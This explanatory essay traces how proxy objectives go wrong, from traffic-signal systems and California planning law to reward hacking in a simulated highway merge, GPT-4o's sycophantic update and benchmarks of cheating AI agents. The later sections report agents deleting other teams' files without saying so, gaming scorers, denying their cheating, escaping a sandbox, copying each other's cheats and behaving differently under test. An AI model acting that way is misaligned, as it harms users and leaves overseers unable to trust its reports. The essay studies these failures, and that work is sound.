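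Smith and colleagues compared Surtrac with the previous signals by driving the 12 busiest routes repeatedly in March and June 2012:

| Measure | Average change |
|---|---|
| Travel time | −26% |
| Number of stops | −31% |
| Time spent waiting | −41% |
| Emissions | −21% |

The averages give more weight to routes with more traffic, and some routes got worse. At midday, 11 of the 12 improved, but only eight did in the morning rush, the afternoon rush and the evening. The old signals were also fairly easy to beat at midday, when none of the nine intersections had a coordinated plan. Smith and colleagues calculated emissions from fuel consumption and did not measure air quality, although the project was funded to improve it. They also didn't measure how long pedestrians waited.

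Several later accounts repeat these figures, but the developers ran the test themselves, with only three or four sets of drives for each period under each system. An independent test would need to include side streets and pedestrians as well as the busiest car routes.

Surtrac's developers soon found that considering vehicle delay alone wasn't enough. *Coping with Real-World Challenges in Real-Time Urban Traffic Control* (Xie, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes changes they made after watching the signals for a year. When a bus at a stop beside the signal blocks a lane and the traffic behind it can't use the green light, the revised controller can give that time to another street. In simulations, this helped both cars and buses when each bus stopped for 40 seconds, but made bus journeys take longer when each stopped for 20 seconds.

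Pedestrians posed a harder problem. One intersection on Penn Avenue had about 1,800 vehicles and 10 presses of the walk button an hour. Xie and colleagues note that vehicles have high priority there even if the objective is to minimize person delay. Each walk signal interrupts the main traffic for 39 seconds. About 20 cars arrive in that time and wait about 20 seconds on average, so by a rough calculation drivers lose 380 seconds in total, plus the time the queue takes to clear.

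If each car has one occupant and 10 pedestrians arrive per hour, a controller could reduce total person delay by letting them collect and cross together. With a walk signal every T seconds, the total delay per hour is

10 × T/2 + 380 × 3,600/T

The first term is the pedestrians' waiting time and the second is the drivers'. The total is lowest when T is about 523 seconds, or nearly nine minutes. Ten button presses may represent more than ten people, since those who arrive later don't need to press again. But even if each press represented three people, the best interval would be about five minutes.

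Minimizing person delay would therefore help the bus but leave a pedestrian at this crossing waiting for several minutes. Xie and colleagues accept that pedestrians' waits should have a reasonably short limit. Their remedy was to time the walk signal better. The busy intersection next door alerts the controller when its main flow is about to start, and the controller fits the walk signal into a gap in the traffic. The longest waits they measured on one day in May 2013 were comparable to the average wait that a standard engineering formula predicted.

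### What pedestrians complained about

The complaints continued as Surtrac spread. Daniels (2015) reports in *CMU, Pittsburgh's Surtrac program aims to ease traffic congestion* that pedestrians near the Bakery Square development found the timing between the walk lights and the signals confusing, and that the timing had to change. Todd Derr, a volunteer with the cycling and walking group BikePGH, said in The Pitt News' *Traffic signals get smart* that pressing the walk button didn't seem to bring the signal any sooner. He thought this encouraged jaywalking in practice.

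Mobility Lab's *In Pittsburgh, machine learning improves traffic for all road users* (2018) describes people stranded at lights that favored cars and says the operators responded quickly. Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights* reports that pedestrians and cyclists noticed longer waits while cars idled less, and attributes the waits to cameras trained on vehicles. Nick Ross, the city's chief traffic engineer, said the first version was "very good at moving cars" but had some flaws inherent in adaptive systems.

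Cameras explain only part of this. The original objective was vehicle delay, so even a perfect count of pedestrians would have made no difference unless engineers also gave pedestrian waiting time a weight or a limit. Adding the weight without the cameras would not have worked either, because button presses would have been the controller's only data on pedestrians.

The city later asked for an upgrade at all 50 of its Surtrac intersections. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* describes new coordination between the traffic and walk signals. Based on selected intersections, the developers forecast that this would increase the share of time that pedestrians have a walk signal by 20% to 70%. At the crossing in the table above, increasing the walk signal from 10 seconds to 15 in a 100-second cycle would cut the average wait from 40.5 seconds to about 36. None of these accounts gives pedestrians'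 average waits before and after the upgrade.

Karen Lightman, who directed the university's Metro21 programme, told Mobility Lab that its researchers could show what the technology could do, but officials had to decide whether cyclists, buses or cars came first. Pittsburgh's priorities broadened. Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022) reported plans to expand Surtrac to nearly 150 more intersections, partly to reduce bus idling. Later that year, Thompson-Graves's *SPC Traffic Ops and Safety Meeting* (2022) listed an "Advanced Multimodal Adaptive Signal System" among the city's upcoming purchases. The goals of a related pedestrian-detection trial included less jaywalking and less delay for all modes of travel.

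Miovision, a Canadian traffic technology company, bought Surtrac's developer in 2022 and says the system accounts for all modes of travel. It is unclear how many of Pittsburgh's signals run Surtrac in 2026, or what weights they use. In August 2026, the City of Pittsburgh's *City Awarded More Than $1.5 Million to Improve Intersection Safety* presented new signal spending as a way to make streets safer for people walking, cycling, driving or using transit.

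### Google's Green Light

Green Light, which Google launched in 2023, uses driving data from Google Maps to model traffic and recommend changes to a city's existing signal timing plans. The city's engineers decide whether to make them. Google Research's *Green Light* gives the aim as less stop-and-go traffic and less pollution. It says half of the emissions at intersections come from vehicles accelerating after a stop, so stops serve as a proxy for emissions, much as they did in TRANSYT.

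Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) reported that Project Green Light covered 114 intersections in Boston and was live in 18 cities. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that the city has retimed or coordinated more than 100 intersections. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) reported that by July 2026 about 20 cities were taking part and Vancouver had agreed to join. Vancouver can withdraw with 60 days' notice.

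Evidence of the results has grown more slowly. Google says early numbers indicate a potential for up to 30% fewer stops and 10% lower emissions at intersections. "Up to" describes the best case, but a city needs the average across all the intersections it changed, including any that got worse. When the project covered 12 cities, Popular Science noted that Google had published no official numbers. The 2025 announcement still described the figures as early and potential. Independent evaluators could retime some intersections, leave similar ones unchanged, and compare journey times, stops and pedestrians' waits between the two groups.

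Google also gives each city reports on its results, such as how many stops drivers have saved at an intersection. Google expects these reports to encourage cities to accept more recommendations. Engineers who judged a change by stops saved alone could approve a longer cycle that makes pedestrians wait longer. They can prevent this when they review each recommendation, provided they have data on pedestrians.

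Some cities now use red lights to slow drivers down. *Some US cities have begun rewarding careful drivers with fewer red lights* (McMurray, 2026) describes signals in Albuquerque and Portland that stay red until a vehicle approaches and turn green much earlier for drivers within the speed limit. At the first intersection Portland tested, the average speed fell from 39 miles per hour to the limit of 30. Albuquerque credits its version with a sharp drop in crashes and injuries. These signals make a speeding driver stop even when there is no other traffic, and TRANSYT's index would count that stop as a loss even though it is intended.

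### California's Senate Bill 743

Delay also influenced what cities built. Under the California Environmental Quality Act, public agencies must study the environmental effects of many proposed buildings and roads before approving them. For decades, they usually judged the effect on traffic by *level of service*, a grade from A to F based largely on car delay. At an intersection with signals, an average delay of 35 to 55 seconds is graded D, and 55 to 80 seconds is graded E.

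Critics of this measure argued that it rewarded wider roads and homes far from city centres. Imagine 100 new apartments near a downtown intersection where the average delay is already 54 seconds. The residents' cars raise the delay to 56 seconds, which lowers the intersection's grade from D to E, and the city may count this as a significant environmental impact. The developer can offer to widen the road or build fewer apartments. A hundred houses at the edge of the region might not lower any intersection's grade, because their traffic spreads over emptier roads. Yet if each downtown household drives 15 miles a day and each household at the edge drives 50, the houses add 5,000 miles of driving a day and the apartments add 1,500.

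Wider roads may not reduce delay for long. A 2011 study by the economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner, cited by Popular Science, found that driving increased when urban areas added road capacity, an effect planners call *induced demand*. A forecast that holds the number of cars constant will overstate the benefit of a new lane. The measure could also count against projects for people who weren't driving, since a bus or bicycle lane that takes space from cars can lower an intersection's grade.

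Governor Jerry Brown signed Senate Bill 743 in September 2013. The law required the state's planning office to propose a new measure that would support lower greenhouse gas emissions, more ways to travel and a wider mix of land uses. The office chose *vehicle miles travelled*, the total distance a project causes people to drive. The state adopted the guidelines in December 2018 and made them mandatory on July 1, 2020. Car delay alone no longer counts as a significant environmental impact under the act, though agencies kept some discretion over how to assess road projects.

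The law changed only a planning measure, so an engineer in California can still set signals with Webster's formula or run a system that minimises vehicle delay. Cities can also keep delay standards in their own plans and ask developers for traffic studies outside the environmental review.

Developers, business groups and some local governments opposed the change, arguing that it would raise the cost of homes in suburbs and rural areas, where residents have few alternatives to driving. A developer can pay to widen an intersection, but has much less control over how far future residents drive. The Two Hundred, a coalition of civil rights leaders, filed a lawsuit in 2018 against state climate and housing policies, including the use of vehicle miles travelled, arguing that these policies would make home ownership harder for Black and Latino families. Supporters replied that long drives cost households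 money too, and that the old measure had made it harder to build homes near jobs and transit.

The rule clearly changed environmental reviews, but its effect on driving and house prices is hard to isolate. It became mandatory during the COVID-19 pandemic, when commuting had fallen sharply, and new housing takes years to plan and build. In 2025, California also exempted much new housing in existing urban areas from environmental review, so later changes in construction could be due to either the rule or the exemption.

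Vehicle miles travelled is a proxy too. It counts a mile in an electric car the same as a mile in a diesel truck, and it doesn't measure crashes or noise. State guidance for housing suggests comparing driving per resident with a threshold 15% below the existing average. If the average resident drives 20 miles a day, the threshold is 17. A development with 1,000 residents who each drive 16 miles a day passes, although it adds 16,000 miles a day. One with 100 residents who each drive 18 miles fails, although it adds only 1,800. Comparing driving per resident makes sense if those people would otherwise live elsewhere and drive more, but it doesn't limit total driving.

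## A simulated highway where the stated goal was wrong

A poor objective can do more harm in a controller trained by reinforcement learning than in SCOOT or Surtrac, whose engineers wrote the procedures that change the lights. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately gave learned controllers slightly wrong objectives, then made the controllers more capable. In one simulation, the controller raised the average speed of traffic by stopping cars on a highway entrance ramp and never letting them in. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a controller earns a high score by doing something its designers did not want.

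### The merge

In the simulation, a ramp joins a straight stretch of highway. Most of the cars follow a standard formula for human driving, in which each driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when the car ahead is too close. The rest are self-driving, and one learned controller sets their acceleration. The controller receives only the position and speed of each self-driving car and of the cars directly in front of and behind it.

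The intended goal was short commutes without much speeding up and slowing down. The proxy replaced commute time with average speed. A later study that reused the task lists the terms of both formulas, and this is the only difference between them. Both give acceleration a weight of 1 and the gaps between cars a weight of 0.1.

Average speed looks like a sensible substitute because faster traffic usually means shorter trips, and a detector can record a car's speed without anyone knowing where the car started or where it's going.

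### How stopped cars raise the average

Suppose 40 cars are on the highway and five self-driving cars are on the ramp, and each has a mile to go. These invented figures compare letting the five cars merge with holding them on the ramp:

| | Cars merge | Ramp stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 40 highway cars | 40 mph | 60 mph |
| Speed of the five ramp cars | 30 mph | 0 mph |
| Average speed | 38.9 mph | 53.3 mph |
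| Highway trip | 90 s | 60 s |
| Ramp trip | 120 s | Never ends |

Merging cars make the drivers behind them brake. If nobody merges, the highway cars speed up. There are eight times as many highway cars as merging cars, so the average speed rises even though the five cars waiting to merge have a speed of zero.

A stopped car also lowers the average speed by the same amount after an hour as in the first second, while its commute time keeps growing. If the five cars merge, the average trip for all 45 cars takes 93 seconds. If they don't, the average time spent so far is 120 seconds after ten minutes and 453 seconds after an hour.

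Holding cars on a ramp can sometimes reduce total travel time. Blocking the ramp saves the 40 highway drivers 1,200 seconds in total. If the five ramp cars could then finish their trips within six minutes of the start, without slowing anyone down, the total time would be lower than if they had merged at once. Traffic lights on real highway ramps hold cars briefly for much the same reason. Scoring the controller on commute time, unlike scoring it on average speed, would reward it for eventually letting the cars go.

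More cars would presumably arrive behind the first five. In the example, blocking still gives the higher average until 22 cars are standing on the ramp. But if the ramp has room for only 15, later arrivals will queue on a local street, and the score will stay high if nobody measures speeds there.

### Larger networks and a sudden change

Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes on the same proxy. Across their experiments, the largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as the smallest.

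On the highway, smaller networks learned to merge the self-driving cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars so that they never merged. Average speed went up, but the score on the intended goal fell sharply. Pan and colleagues plotted the scores against network size and call such a change a "phase transition", by analogy with water freezing.

The example suggests one reason the change might be sudden. Suppose the ramp cars creep at 10 mph but still merge, and the highway cars still have to slow to 40. The average speed is then 36.7 mph, lower than with ordinary merging. Delaying the ramp cars a little makes the score worse, and it gets much better only when they are kept out altogether. A controller that improves by small steps could stay with ordinary merging for a long time. Pan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

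They also varied how coarsely they rounded the controller's acceleration commands for each car. With finer rounding, the proxy score stayed roughly constant while the score on the intended goal fell. An engineer who tracked only average speed would have seen no sign of this decline.

Sudden changes make it risky to assume that a larger controller will do what a small one did in testing, only slightly better. Earlier training runs may give some warning. *SimHack* (2026) describes a tool that uses them to predict when reward hacking will begin in a new run. Its predictions carried over to other model sizes and training settings, although the tool is meant for comparing the risk of different training plans, not for reproducing everything that happens in training.

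### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues tried nine proxies in four settings: road traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and an Atari game. They sorted the faults into three kinds:

| Fault | Example from the traffic tasks | Proxies tried | Intended score fell with larger networks | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
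| Wrong concept | Average speed in place of commute time | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | Speed measured only near the merge | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A formula with the wrong weights has the right terms in the wrong proportions. A formula with the wrong concept measures something other than what the designers care about, as when an elevator controller uses registration time in place of waiting time. A formula with the wrong scope measures the right kind of thing in too few places or for too short a time, as when an elevator's log leaves out the wait before a refused passenger tries again.

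Wrong weights did harm least often here, perhaps because a term with too small a weight still affects the reward. But nine proxies are too few to rank the three kinds, and the kinds overlap. For example, one proxy in the pandemic task left out the political cost of lockdowns, and the controller kept strict rules in place even when few people were infected. Pan and colleagues class this as a wrong concept, but it could equally be called a weight of zero.

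The distinction still helps when repairing an objective. An owner can fix a weight that is too low by raising it, but in the example no weight on average speed would make the controller release the ramp cars, because that term measures the wrong thing.

### Can software spot the bad controller?

Because the changes were sudden, Pan and colleagues wanted an automatic warning. They gave each detector two controllers, one known to behave acceptably and one unknown, and had it judge whether the unknown one was behaving badly. The detectors compared how likely the two controllers were to take each action in the same situations. A large difference counted as a warning sign.

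They tried two measures of difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, and summarised each over a whole run by its average or its range. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful controller a higher warning score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A detector that guesses at random would score 50% on average.

| Task and fault | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
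|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Merge, wrong scope | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Merge, speed for commute time | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Narrowing highway, wrong weights | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 45% | 60% | 88% |

None of the three detectors worked in every case. On the ramp-blocking task, the two averages were barely better than guessing. The range did better there and on the pandemic task, but it was poor at detecting the proxy with the wrong scope. To pick the best detector for each case, an engineer would need to know in advance what was wrong with the objective.

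It is also unclear whether a better detector of unusual behaviour would find wrong goals. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares eight detectors on a simulated moon landing, with faults such as a stuck control or delayed sensor readings. Average AUROC ranged from 0.495, no better than guessing, to 0.874. The blocked ramp has no such faults, since the cars and sensors all work, and the controller is doing very well by the score it was given.

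A different kind of detector checks the objective itself. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) includes a warning that goes off when the correlation between the proxy and the true goal falls more than 0.5 below its expected value. That would suit the highway, but someone would have to measure commute times for at least a sample of cars, which is often practical. A city could hardly time every trip, but it could pay a few dozen drivers to record theirs, and a single driver stuck on the ramp would be enough to raise questions about the average.

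### A proxy that is good until someone optimizes it

How average speed correlates with the intended goal depends on which driving one samples. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reused the highway and found a positive one when the self-driving cars drove like people. While everybody merges in the usual way, faster traffic means shorter trips. If some of the sample comes from controllers that block the ramp, high speeds go with very long commutes. The negative correlation therefore need not mean that Pan and colleagues had set the controller up to fail.

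Laidlaw and colleagues based their definition of reward hacking on this. They start with a *base policy*, the ordinary behaviour that designers have in mind when they choose a proxy. A measure qualifies as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true goal under that behaviour. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy gives a worse result on the true goal than the base policy. The definition excludes measures that were never reasonable, and it doesn't count a controller as hacking just because it doesn't achieve the best possible result.

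It also suggests a remedy, since the trouble comes from situations that hardly ever arise in ordinary driving. Laidlaw and colleagues train the controller to maximize

proxy score − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under ordinary driving, and χ² measures how far the controller's driving has moved from ordinary driving. χ² is the average of a ratio, minus 1. The ratio is how often a situation occurs under the controller divided by how often it occurs in ordinary driving, and the average is over the controller's own driving.

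Suppose human drivers are stopped on the ramp in 0.1% of situations and a blocking controller's cars in 10%. The ratio of the controller's frequency to the drivers' is 100 for those situations and about 0.9 for the controller's remaining 90%. Its average over the controller's situations is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.9, or about 10.8, so χ² is about 9.8 and its square root about 3.1. If r is 0.3, blocking the ramp is worthwhile only if it raises the proxy by about three standard deviations. If r is 0.9, the proxy is more trustworthy and the required increase drops to about 1.4 standard deviations.

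The highway scores below are in thousands of points on the true goal, and scores closer to zero are better. Each score is the median of five training runs.

| Controller | Score |
|---|---|
| Human-like driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed with the best penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true goal | −0.93 |

Optimizing speed alone gave a result 25 times as bad as human-like driving. With the penalty, training on the same wrong objective closed more than four-fifths of the gap between human-like driving and a controller trained on the right objective. Medians can hide bad runs, though. One variant of the penalty had a median of −1.34 and a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one of its five runs must have gone very wrong.

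Comparing situations rather than actions matters more in some tasks than in others. Pan and colleagues' detectors compared actions, and small differences in action can add up. In the diabetes task, a controller that gave slightly less insulin each time eventually took the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. On the highway, penalties based on actions did nearly as well as penalties based on situations, at −1.29 and −1.33.

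### When nobody knows the correlation

For each version of the penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues reported the strength that gave the best score on the true goal. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object that this is impossible when the true goal is unknown, which is the reason for using a proxy in the first place. They also found that the trained controllers still got into some situations that never occur under the base policy, and the mathematical guarantee does not apply to those situations. They attribute this to too little training of the network that estimates how unfamiliar a situation is, and training it more reduced the problem.

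Their own method considers every possible true goal that has correlation r with the proxy and trains the controller to do as well as it can on the worst of them. If scores are measured in standard deviations from the base policy's average, the worst possible change in the true score is

r × z − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − z²)

where z is the rise in the proxy. Suppose the blocking controller raises average speed by two standard deviations, with r at 0.3 and χ² at 9.8 as before. The worst case is 0.6 − 2.3, or 1.7 standard deviations below ordinary driving. The controller would do better to leave the ramp alone.

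In the traffic and pandemic tasks, this method gave higher and steadier scores than Laidlaw and colleagues' over a wide range of possible goals. But someone still has to choose r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and used 0.3 for traffic. A low value makes the controller cautious, and may stop it from finding a better way to merge if human drivers rarely merge that way.

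A second version assumes that the true goal is a weighted sum of known terms, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. Engineers can then see which weights would hurt the controller most and reconsider those terms. This version lost much of its advantage when the true goal included a term missing from the list. On the highway, the ramp was blocked because the stated goal left out commute time, so this version helps less with that fault than with wrong weights.

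### Correcting the objective from comparisons

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the designers' formula and add a correction to it. A person compares a run by the controller with a run by a reference driver and picks the better one. If the formula already ranks the two correctly, the correction is meant to leave it unchanged. If not, the correction mainly lowers the score for what happened in the worse run. The controller then trains again on the corrected formula, and the process repeats.

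On the example highway, the run with the blocked ramp scores 53.3 under the formula, and the run with merging scores 38.9. When a person prefers the run with merging, the program learns to subtract points for cars standing on the ramp, which the formula doesn't do. Otis's engineers made a similar correction by hand when customers complained about rare long waits. The person has to look at the ramp, because someone who watched only the highway would also prefer the blocked run.

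Across the four tasks in the study, this generally worked better than learning an objective from comparisons alone. But in the traffic task, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that their method never beat all the alternatives at once by a statistically significant margin, though none of them beat it after the first round. They averaged their results over only three training runs. The comparisons also came from a program that used the true goal, with some random error, because paying experts for so many judgements would have cost too much. Real people might find it harder to judge a whole run of traffic, or disagree about how long a driver on the ramp should have to wait.

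### From the simulator to a real road

All three later studies reused Pan and colleagues' tasks, so they confirm that optimizing average speed on this highway leads to a blocked ramp, but they are not independent evidence about other roads. Zhang (2021) reports that learned driving controllers can perform much worse in traffic conditions they were not trained on, but describes one that coped with a range of traffic flows and road layouts. A different number of cars on the ramp could change which strategy gives the highest average speed.

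The simulated drivers never complained, whatever the controller did. Real drivers would honk or call the highway authority, and somebody would probably switch the controller off within the hour. But a controller that only made every car on the ramp wait an extra two minutes might run for years, much like a walk signal that takes too long to change.

Pan and colleagues also chose proxies that they expected to be wrong, so the harm done by five of the nine is weak evidence of how often an engineer's honest attempt would do harm. Their results don't show that greater capability always makes a wrong objective more dangerous, either. Their networks were tiny by the standards of current language models, and four of the nine proxies did no harm at any size they tried. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend among AI models that write software. Nearly all of them did well on the tests they could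 see, and the stronger models' scores dropped less on hidden tests, though even the strongest scored lower on those.

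## Chatbots and AI agents: what changes when the optimizer is more capable

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally gave a language model a faulty objective, as Pan and colleagues had done deliberately with their highway controllers. An update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, made it *sycophantic*. The new version flattered people, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

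### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains an update. Engineers take a model already trained on large amounts of data, train it further on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written guidelines, and whether users like it. Engineers give each signal a weight, like the four terms in Otis's formula.

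The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users can press after an answer. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

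Invented scores for two answers to the same question show how this can happen:

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal | 8 | 5 |
| New signal A | 5 | 9 |
| New signal B | 5 | 9 |
| Total if A has 25% of the weight | 7.25 | 6 |
| Total if A and B have 25% each | 6.5 | 7 |

If engineers tested A and B separately, the candid answer would still win both times. OpenAI named only one new reward signal, but other changes that favor agreement could add up in the same way.

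Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in the release process measured it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite their concerns because the test results and user response were good, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

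The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal the fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, which the new signal also rewarded. A good result showed that the training had worked but gave little evidence of whether the objective was right. An elevator company would make the same mistake if it tuned a controller to shorten registration times and then used registration times to check the service.

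The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

User feedback thus helped cause GPT‑4o's flattery and later helped reveal it. A thumbs-up rates one answer, usually moments after the user reads it, while a person who complains about flattery has often seen a pattern over many answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The company planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help, although users can stay satisfied for months with a chatbot that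 flatters them.

OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests, offer early versions to volunteers, and let people's concerns about behavior block a release even when the measurements look good. The last promise goes further than Otis's response to its customers, which was to add a term to the formula. OpenAI also planned to let users choose among several personalities, because no single default could suit its 500 million weekly users. Building owners make a similar choice when they set a target for waiting time, but they make it for everybody else.

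Both accounts come from the company itself, and neither gives the weights, the test scores or the number of complaints.

### More ways to satisfy the objective

Crites and Barto's elevator program could only stop at the next floor or pass it. An *AI agent*, a model that carries out tasks by using software, can run any command its permissions allow. Nobody can list in advance all the ways an agent might satisfy an objective without doing what the user wanted, so researchers give agents ordinary tasks and count how often this happens.

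The security company Gray Swan publishes such counts for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments. Researchers run each variant five times and count an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. This did free up space, just as keeping people waiting in the lobby does reduce the distance that elevator cars travel.

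| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Some of the most capable models cheated least, so these results don't support a simple rule that more capable systems cheat more. They also suggest that developers can reduce cheating from one version to the next, as Anthropic seems to have done between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. But the margins of error are wide, and the true cheating rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself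 but also sells private ones to developers.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, got a less encouraging result when it tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of the task or broke the rules, and it did not prompt any model to cheat. The cheating rates are lower bounds because AISI's detection software may have missed some cases.

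Models can also cheat less often without causing less harm. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect and do more damage. If a model cheats in 8% of tasks and each case costs $100, the average loss is $8 per task. A more capable model that cheats in only 0.8% of tasks causes the same average loss if each case costs $1,000.

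Hard constraints are weaker here too, at least when developers write them as instructions. An elevator's program can remove the option of passing a rider's floor, but a ban in an agent's instructions relies on the model to comply. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment with 22 models in which the strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. For four of the models, the instructions sometimes made cheating more common.

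Developers can build something closer to an elevator's hard constraint by withholding permissions. An agent without permission to delete other teams' files cannot delete them, however it interprets its instructions. This works only for actions that someone has foreseen, and only while the agent cannot get around the restriction. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from a supposedly offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

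Agents that share their work can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. Agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted cheated 94% of the time. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. On new problems, with nothing in the shared record to copy, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat kept cheating, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

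A building manager who corrects a bad setting in one elevator group doesn't have to worry that another group has learned it. In Vaid's experiments, marking the cheat as wrong was not enough to stop it, and the last result suggests that deleting it from the record wouldn't be either, so the team might have to replace every agent that had seen it.

### Faults that nobody feels

A passenger who has waited two minutes for an elevator knows it and can complain the same day. Someone who asks an agent to write software may learn only that the software passed its tests. If the agent weakened the tests, the user won't know to complain until the program fails, perhaps months later. Flattery is even harder to notice because the user may enjoy it.

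Users report many faults in AI agents but probably miss others. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 incidents from public posts and presents them as reports, not verified events. An AI classifier labelled about 43% as overeagerness, 17% as destructive actions and 9% as sycophancy, and one report can have several labels. It labelled only 1.2% as tampering with tests. Tampering may be rare, but successful tampering is also the kind of fault users are least likely to see. As with the lobby mirrors, a low number of complaints is weak evidence of good service.

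By the same classification, 79% of the incidents did no damage or caused losses that the user could recover. Another 121, or 3.4%, involved irreversible or critical harm. The posts can't be used to estimate how often agents cause such harm, because nobody knows how many tasks went well and were never posted about, and a company that suffers serious damage may prefer not to post about it.

### Systems that recognise a test

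An elevator controller follows the same procedure in a simulator as in a building, so if the results differ, the cause is the passengers' behavior or an inaccurate simulation. But a language model can detect signs that it is probably being tested, and may then act differently.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but never when it detects signs of a test. If it detects those signs in half of the tests, researchers will measure a misbehavior rate of 5%. If a later version detects them in 90% of the tests, researchers will measure 1%, even though the model misbehaves just as often in ordinary tasks.

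Recent models suspect tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43% of the audit transcripts, they linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three other recent Claude models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to near the American level within a few months.

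Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test, though the example assumed they do. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving it in opposite directions. A model that misreads the purpose of a test may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

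This is why cheema's main complaint matters. Anthropic reported how often test awareness affected a choice but said little about whether those choices made the results look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't correct the scores.

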